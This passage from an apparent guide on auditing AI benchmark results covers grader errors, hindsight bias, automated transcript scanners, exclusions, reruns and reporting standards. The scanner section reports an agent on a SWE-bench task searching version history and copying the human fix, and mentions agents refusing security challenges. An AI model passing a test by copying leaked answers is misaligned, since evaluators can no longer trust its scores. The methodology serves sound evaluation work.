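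Checking only the failures can raise the score but not lower it, because the reader never looks at the 3 undeserved passes. It can even make an accurate score inaccurate. If the grader had made five mistakes in each direction, the measured score would have been correct at 70%, and correcting only the failures would have raised it to 72.5%. The SWE-bench Verified audit had a similar limit, since it covered only problems that o3 had not solved consistently.

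Which kind of mistake is more common depends on the test. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a check of runs on OSWorld-Verified, where an agent operates a desktop computer. The researchers read every run marked as a success and found none that had been marked wrongly, but two annotators agreed that 34 runs marked as failures had succeeded. In one, the agent had to name a photograph after the mountain in it and wrote "Mount Huashan", but the grader accepted only "Mount Hua" and "Huashan Mountain".

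On one task in *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a test of vocabulary in many languages, people checked 121 answers and found that the grader had wrongly accepted 10.7% and wrongly rejected 1.7%. These errors made the score about 9 points too high, and correcting only the wrong rejections would have raised it further.

A review of failures is still useful for learning why a model failed. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports a review of 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that a judge model had rejected. The models had translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Reviewers attributed only 4 of the rejections to bad translations. They attributed the other 50 to the judge, a defective statement or both. The reviewers catch about 82.5% of real errors, so dividing 4 by 0.825 gives at most about five real errors among the 54. However, Opus 5.5 did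 the first stage of the review, including for its own translations. A review of rejections also can't show how many bad translations the judge accepted.

### Hindsight and blind audits

A reader who knows that an answer was marked wrong tends to look for a reason, and an ambiguous phrase in the prompt can start to look like an obvious flaw. The reader may not notice the same phrase in a transcript marked right. This is an example of hindsight bias, in which the evidence for an outcome seems clearer once people know the outcome.

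*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) compared an informed audit with a blind one. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and each person then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from the interviews. The researchers wanted to know whether it predicted wrongly because the interviews lacked the necessary evidence.

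In the informed audit, Claude Opus 5.5 saw the interview, the person's answer, the prediction and GPT-5's reasoning. It found evidence that favoured some options over others for 63% of the 60 correct predictions, but only 15% of the 453 wrong ones. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that GPT-5 succeeds when the interview contains good evidence.

In the blind audit, Opus 5.5 saw only the interview and the question, and it found relevant evidence in 52% of 782 cases. GPT-5 was right in 43.1% of the cases with evidence and 41.0% of those without, a difference of 2.1 points (95% interval −4.7 to 8.7). The strong link between evidence and accuracy in the informed audit had almost disappeared.

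Hindsight is a likely explanation, though the two auditors weren't answering quite the same question. The informed auditor looked for evidence that would separate the options, while the blind auditor counted anything relevant to the decision. No human adjudicated the auditors' labels. A second model, working blind, agreed with the first in 81% of cases about whether evidence existed. The study concerns predictions about people, so it doesn't measure how much hindsight distorts audits of benchmarks.

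Blinding the review takes little effort. A reader can first judge whether the item and prompt are fair without seeing the answer, then mark the answer without seeing the official mark or the model's name, and then compare the two marks. Blinding will be imperfect for agents because their transcripts often end with a message that the task succeeded or failed.

### Automated transcript review

A single agent task can produce more text than anyone could read, so researchers increasingly have models search the transcripts. The simplest tool is a keyword search, which misses a lot. When an agent did worse than expected on a set of security challenges, Dubois and colleagues searched its transcripts for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but reading the transcripts revealed clear refusals that contained none of these words.

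Mohl and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scanners for four kinds of fault in agent benchmarks. People then checked 742 transcripts from a test set, both flagged and unflagged. The table gives the share of faulty transcripts that each scanner caught and the share of its flags that people confirmed.

| Fault | Caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 flags confirmed | Sonnet 4.6 flags confirmed |
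|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model had access to the answer | 70% | 42% | 39% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 37% | 31% |
| Task open to guessing | 93% | 44% | 62% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 16% | 12% |

Many of these estimates are rough because some faults were rare. People confirmed broken tools in only ten of the transcripts they checked. When a fault is rare, a scanner can catch most cases of it and still be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags. Suppose 30 of 1,000 transcripts have broken tools, and a scanner catches 74% of them while flagging 11% of the clean ones. It will flag about 22 transcripts correctly and about 107 incorrectly.

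The scanners found some problems that would have been hard to find by hand. In one SWE-bench Verified task, Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's version history, found the human fix and copied it, including the comment that explained it. The GPT-5.4 scanner caught this. But the same scanner raised a false alarm about a customer-service test, because it treated an order number mentioned in the conversation as leaked information. The Sonnet scanner recognized that the customer was relying on the agent to provide the number.

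Scanners also can't find a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript. While developing theirs, Mohl and colleagues planted the solution in some tasks. The models often tried to do the work without it, sometimes failing, so the transcript showed little sign that the answer had been available.

The human marks aren't a perfect standard either. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as a fault, and on the test set they could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have influenced them. Models can do better on a narrower task. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of flags confirmed. Gemini's F1 score against expert judgments was 0.90, compared with 0.74 for the best single scanner in the transcript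 study.

For now, a scanner is most useful for deciding what people should read first. People need to confirm its flags and read a random sample of what it didn't flag.

### From the candidate pool to the total

Reading transcripts can't reveal cases that have no transcript or were removed before the count. To find these, the researcher has to account for every case. In an invented example, a study begins with 1,200 candidate items. The researcher removes 200 duplicates, loses 60 runs to crashes, sets aside 40 unreadable answers and grades the remaining 900, of which 648 are right. That is 72% of the graded answers but 64.8% of the 1,000 items the researcher meant to test.

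Detecting selection bias requires checking whether the outcome could have affected each exclusion, including those made in routine cleaning. Removing duplicates before the run is harmless, but dropping crashed runs and unreadable answers may not be. Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs in their worked example and note that the right treatment depends on the purpose of the analysis. In an analysis of how often an agent finishes its work, an incomplete run is a failure.

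The count can't include candidates that nobody recorded, such as the prompts that Marcus and Davis tried on AI Dungeon and dropped. A provider's usage records can sometimes help, because they show the number of requests even if the researcher didn't keep the answers.

### Changing one thing and rerunning

Finding a fault doesn't establish that it caused the result. The blogger who restored the missing phrase "I believe the best answer is" to Anthropic's sycophancy test found that its absence explained very little of the result. To check a suspected fault, researchers should rerun the test with only that fault corrected, keeping the items, model version, settings and grader the same. They should also rerun the faulty version, since a commercial model may have changed since the first run. If the suspected fault is in the grader, they can regrade the saved answers.

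The comparison should be item by item. Suppose that on 200 items, a corrected prompt turns 12 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones, so the score rises by 4 points. If the correction made no difference, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The improvement may be real, but confirming it would take more items or repeated runs.

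If fixing a suspected fault doesn't change the score, the fault may still matter, because a second fault can hide the effect. For example, restoring a question that truncation had removed won't raise the score if the grader can't parse the answers. The researcher then has to fix both faults and test them together. But fixing faults until the score looks right, and then stopping, introduces selection bias again. It is safer to list the suspected faults in advance, test them all and report every result.

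## What to publish so that others can check

Outsiders can run most of these checks only if the researchers publish the necessary material. The MIT students could find the swapped arguments because they had the code, but outsiders can't check the TaskRabbit story without its prompts and transcript.

### The questions an auditor will ask

Researchers can decide what to publish by asking what an auditor would need to know. Each row of the table covers something that could change a study's conclusion.

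| Auditor's question | What the researchers should publish |
|---|---|
| Did the prompt fairly test the claim? | The full text sent for every item, including system instructions and template markers |
| Which model answered? | The exact version, the provider and the dates of the runs |
| Under what conditions does the score hold? | Temperature, token limit, reasoning setting and other sampling settings |
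| Is this the best of many results? | The number of runs, prompts and model versions tried, and the rule for combining them |
| Could the choice of cases have produced the result? | The rule for choosing the items, and the rule for choosing the examples shown |
| What is the denominator? | Every exclusion, with its reason and the stage at which it happened |
| Are the marks right? | The grader's code, or the instructions given to a human or model grader |
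| Would another grader reach the same score? | All raw outputs, including refusals and error messages |
| Did the researchers adjust the study to suit the result? | A dated list of changes made after they had seen any results |

A template with blanks in it can't replace the text actually sent, because some faults appear only when the script fills it in.

To check a result, others need to know which provider served the model and which software ran the evaluation, as well as the model's name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because they allow different context lengths. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the testers used different software.

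The grader's rule matters even when grading requires no judgement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give two values for Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79. The model's total error was identical, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. A reader who saw only the word "perplexity" could think the two values came from different models.

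The International Network advises evaluators to record any changes they make, why they made them, and how the changes affected the results. Marcus and Davis did much of this in 2020 when they published both versions of the prompts they had corrected. The Network also recommends preregistration, which lets an auditor compare the researchers' plan with what they did.

### Labels for the number of tries

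OpenAI was early to report the number of tries behind its sample texts, doing so when it announced GPT-2 in 2019. The best-known sample, a news story about unicorns, was labelled "10 tries", so readers knew that nobody had picked it from thousands.

The label doesn't show whether someone stopped at the first good story or generated ten and kept the best. If the tenth story was the first good one, the model's rate of good stories could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 34%. A more useful label would give the stopping rule and the number of good stories among the ten. Publishing the other nine would be better still, because readers could apply their own standard.

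### Random transcripts beside the chosen ones

Researchers who show chosen transcripts should also publish a random set from the same runs and label the two sets separately. Readers can then see whether the chosen examples are typical.

The random draw of transcripts has to be hard to manipulate. Suppose 80 of 400 transcripts contain an embarrassing fault. A random set of 30 has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including none of them. But a researcher could use a script to quickly draw 1,000 sets, and would then have about a 60% chance of finding at least one without the fault to publish as "random".

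The simplest protection is to publish every transcript and let readers draw their own sample. If that isn't possible, researchers can number the transcripts and publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. They can also announce a rule for choosing the sample from a future public random number, such as a lottery result. Because the rule and the number determine the sample, researchers can't redraw it, and an auditor with access to the file can use the hash to confirm that nobody edited it.

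### A complete report for an invented study

Suppose a study of everyday arithmetic reports "75% accuracy". The researchers started with 500 candidate items and tested 400. The model gave 380 readable answers, of which 285 were correct, and the researchers had tried three prompts. The report below gives enough detail to distinguish this study from others that could have the same headline.

| Part of the report | Entry |
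|---|---|
| Claim | How often the model solves everyday arithmetic problems in one try, without tools or worked examples |
| Candidate items | 500, from a named collection of school exercises |
| Removed before any run | 20 (12 duplicates and 8 with disputed answers) |
| Used to choose the prompt | 80, drawn at random |
| Tested | The remaining 400, once each |
| Prompts tried on the 80 items | A: 58 correct; B: 54; C: 47. The researchers used A for the final test |
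| Model and settings | Exact version and provider; 3 June 2026; temperature 0.7; limit of 1,000 tokens |
| No readable answer | 20 (14 reached the token limit and 6 were refusals), counted as not correct |
| Grader | A published program that compares the final number with the official answer |
| Change after seeing results | The program at first rejected answers with a currency symbol. Correcting this and regrading every answer raised the number correct from 273 to 285 |
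| Files | The full prompt and raw output for all 640 runs (240 to choose the prompt and 400 in the final test) |
| Transcripts shown | 5 chosen to illustrate mistakes and 30 drawn at random from the final test |

The headline of 75% is the share of readable answers:

$$\frac{285}{380} = 75\% \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{285}{400} = 71.25\%$$

The second figure is the share of all tested items. If every missing answer would have been right, the model would have solved 305 of the 400, or 76.25%. The standard error of the 71.25% is about 2.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 67% to 76%. The researchers can now replace "75% accuracy" with a statement that others can check:

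> The model correctly answered 285 of 400 arithmetic items in one try with prompt A on 3 June 2026 (71.25%; 95% interval 67–76%). It gave no readable answer to 20 items, and 75% of its 380 readable answers were correct. The researchers used 80 other items to choose prompt A from three prompts.

An auditor can rerun the 14 cut-off items with a higher token limit to see how much of the shortfall came from the limit. Someone who thinks the grader should have rejected currency symbols can calculate that the score would then have been 273 of 400, or 68.25%. The auditor can also check whether the 20 items removed at the start were duplicates or had disputed answers.

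A much worse study could report the same headline result. Suppose another team also got 285 correct out of 380 readable answers, but had left out 100 of its 500 candidates because the model failed them in a trial run. If the model failed them again, it would score 57% on all 500. Suppose the team also ran all three prompts on the 400 remaining items and published only the best score. If the prompts were equally good, choosing the best score would raise the result by up to about 1.9 points on average through luck alone. Readers couldn't tell the two studies apart unless both reported their exclusions and the number of prompts they tried.

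The first study's final score excludes the 80 items used to choose the prompt. The International Network calls failing to separate tuning items from test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but says the number of items usually matters more than the percentage.

The invented study roughly reverses those shares, which makes sense with only three prompts to compare. With 80 items, the researchers might pick a slightly worse prompt by chance, but this wouldn't bias the final score. If they had kept only 120 items for the final test, the interval would have been almost twice as wide.

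### What current standards require

Three recent efforts cover parts of this list. One is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the American agency NIST. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The last of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The International Network's document, published in July, builds on the draft and still links to the January version. That month NIST also released another draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. Both drafts are voluntary, so neither provides a record of compliance to examine.

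STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts, including some from AI companies, and describe it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It concerns how well developers report a test, not how good the test is.

The third is Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public database for evaluation results. It is meant to make results from many sources comparable, so it accepts incomplete records. The table compares the three on the main points. It uses the International Network's document for the practices that build on NIST's draft.

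| Point | International Network | STREAM | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Keep all inputs and prompt templates | Describe how testers elicited answers, and show an example item | Optional file with the prompt for each item |
| Model | Version and provider | Exact version and active safety measures | Model name, and provider or software if known |
| Sampling settings | Document and justify | No separate question | Optional fields |
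| Tries | Number of trials and the rule for combining them | Number of runs | Optional field |
| Grader | Scoring settings, and logs from any model used as a judge | Scoring method, and whether anyone compared a model judge with other graders | Type, range and direction of the score |
| Raw outputs | Keep full logs | Show an example response | Optional file |
| Changes | What changed, why and with what effect | Whether developers set conditions in advance that would disprove their conclusion | Visible corrections, with the original record preserved |

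The International Network's list is the most thorough, but much of it concerns records that evaluators should keep rather than publish, so they could follow it and still leave readers unable to check the score. STREAM is aimed at published reports, but its checklist has no separate question about dropped answers. A report on the invented study could give 400 items, one run and 75% accuracy, and readers would learn about the 20 missing answers only if the description of the scoring method mentioned them.

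The best evidence on STREAM comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which compared the standard with reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met any of the other seven, which include giving an example question and describing elicitation in full.

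Individual tests were reported less fully than this combined result suggests. The best-reported test of o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while no test of Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than 5 of 19. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so these figures don't show whether developers have since followed it. Reed and colleagues helped write the standard they applied, but they sent their assessments to the companies and invited objections.

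Incomplete reporting can mislead readers. For example, OpenAI tested o3 on laboratory virology questions, asking it to pick one correct option for each. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's developers later recommended requiring every correct option, and under that harder rule o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but had not explained that it might be too easy to reveal a difference between the models.

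Every Eval Ever gives a broader view of reporting, covering more than 200,000 results collected in 31 formats by May 2026. With each format weighted equally, only 23% of records on average included the temperature and 27% the platform that ran the model. The platform was unknown or missing in 98% of all records. Contributors took many of the results from papers and leaderboards, so the gaps mostly reflect what the original evaluators had published rather than a failure to follow the project's new format.

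Optional files can still be very useful. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared their answers, item by item, with the official records. On one reasoning test, the Pythia models' official answers were blank and had scored zero. In the rerun, the models wrote answers and scored low, but above zero. Anyone who had only the official totals would have blamed the models for a fault in the official run.

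### A self-audit that relied on saved outputs

Sarkar (2026) audited his own evaluation in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, published in September 2026. In the evaluation, he had asked eight models, several times each, to turn a written prompt into a structured list of its rules and conditions. He had then ranked the models by how closely their lists matched from one run to the next. In the audit, he checked seven claims and assumptions behind the study.

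| Claim or assumption | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least consistent model | Strongly supported: it stayed last in 99% of random redraws of the prompts |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most consistent | Unsupported: it stayed first in 68%, and its score came from only three prompts |
| The ranking doesn't depend on how he merged repeated measurements | Another reasonable rule changed the results for four of the eight models |
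| Results settle after a certain number of runs | 50 or 80 of 98 cases settled early, depending on how he read one setting |
| Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu can't be reached for this task | Withdrawn: a 60-second limit in his own software may have cut them off |
| A consistent list is a correct list | Unsupported: the most consistent models were not always the most accurate |
| Someone else can rerun the study | False: four of the eight models were no longer available |

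Only one of the seven remained strongly supported. This was one researcher's study of a specialised task, with results from at most 22 prompts per model, so it doesn't show how often other evaluations would fail a similar audit. But he knew the data well, and an outsider with only the ranking could not have found most of the problems he found.

Sarkar ran the models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When he checked on 17 August, the commercial service he had used no longer offered 10 of the 15 models named in the study. The models were open, so someone could try running copies elsewhere, but might not reproduce the service's settings. If a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can't run copies of it.

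Raw outputs are well worth keeping because they allow new analyses after a model is withdrawn. Sarkar had saved 293 of them, so he could compare the models' lists with the rules marked in the prompts without querying any model again. About one in five entries that a model claimed to have copied matched no marked rule. If he had saved only the consistency scores, he could not have measured this for the withdrawn models. Saved answers also let researchers apply a new grader, which is why Karmakar and Chatterjee kept theirs.

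Researchers should also save error messages, time limits and failed requests along with the answers. The audit found that all 27 recorded attempts with a DeepSeek model had failed. Sarkar suspects that the time limit caused the failures but can't test this because the model was no longer available by August.

### Leaks, danger, privacy and cost

The risk of **leaking test items** is a serious objection to publishing everything, because a transcript usually contains the question and often the answer. Developers may then train on these items, deliberately or not. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends holding back part of each test. If a model does much better on the public part than on the hidden part, it may have been trained on the public items.

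The hidden part must be large enough to detect a difference. If a model scores 75% on 300 public items and 65% on 100 hidden ones, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so chance could still explain it. The Canadian department also argues that developers can generate new training data from public items, so only withholding a large share of the test greatly reduces the risk. It does not specify the exact share.

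An outside body can also hold the whole test, as NIST (2026) does in its programme of voluntary tests on hidden data. This protects the items, but readers have to trust the operator's prompts and grading. The operator can reduce that problem by publishing an example item, its grading rules and the full count of exclusions.

Delayed release suits tests that developers will eventually retire. Researchers can publish a hash of the items and transcripts immediately and release the files later, so that readers can confirm nobody changed the files in between. But the model may no longer be available by then, as was true of half the models in Sarkar's ranking after ten weeks. An outside auditor should therefore see the material while the tests can still be rerun.

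**Dangerous content** is a good reason to withhold some details permanently. A transcript might explain how to make a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests different levels of access for the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in its report.

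People might use this objection to withhold more than it usually justifies. Publishing a recipe may be dangerous, but publishing the number of items, the number of tries and the reasons for exclusions rarely is. Reed and colleagues note that developers can usually remove the sensitive parts of an example question and still show readers what kind of task it is.

When transcripts contain real conversations, medical details or interviews, removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, because readers can identify someone from the job, family and history described in an hour-long interview. Delaying publication doesn't solve this. Researchers can ask participants before the study for consent to publish, or let auditors read the files on a secure computer without taking copies. If they publish edited transcripts, they should mark every edit, because changing a prompt can change the model's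 answer.

Cost is a weak objection to saving ordinary text. The 640 runs in the invented study would take up about 2 megabytes if each contained 500 words. But agent transcripts can be far larger, and checking them for private or dangerous material takes staff time. The International Network acknowledges that small evaluators may not be able to do everything, and leaves open what they should do first. Prompts, raw outputs and the list of exclusions are a sensible priority because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. Rerunning evaluations can cost much more than saving the files. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

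Outside auditors can check material that the public can't see, but only if they have enough access and independence. They should get the complete file, draw the random sample themselves and state publicly what they checked, what they couldn't check and who paid them. Readers should also know whether the developer could block publication, as OpenAI could with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers still have to trust the auditors, so researchers should use this kind of audit only for material they can't safely publish.
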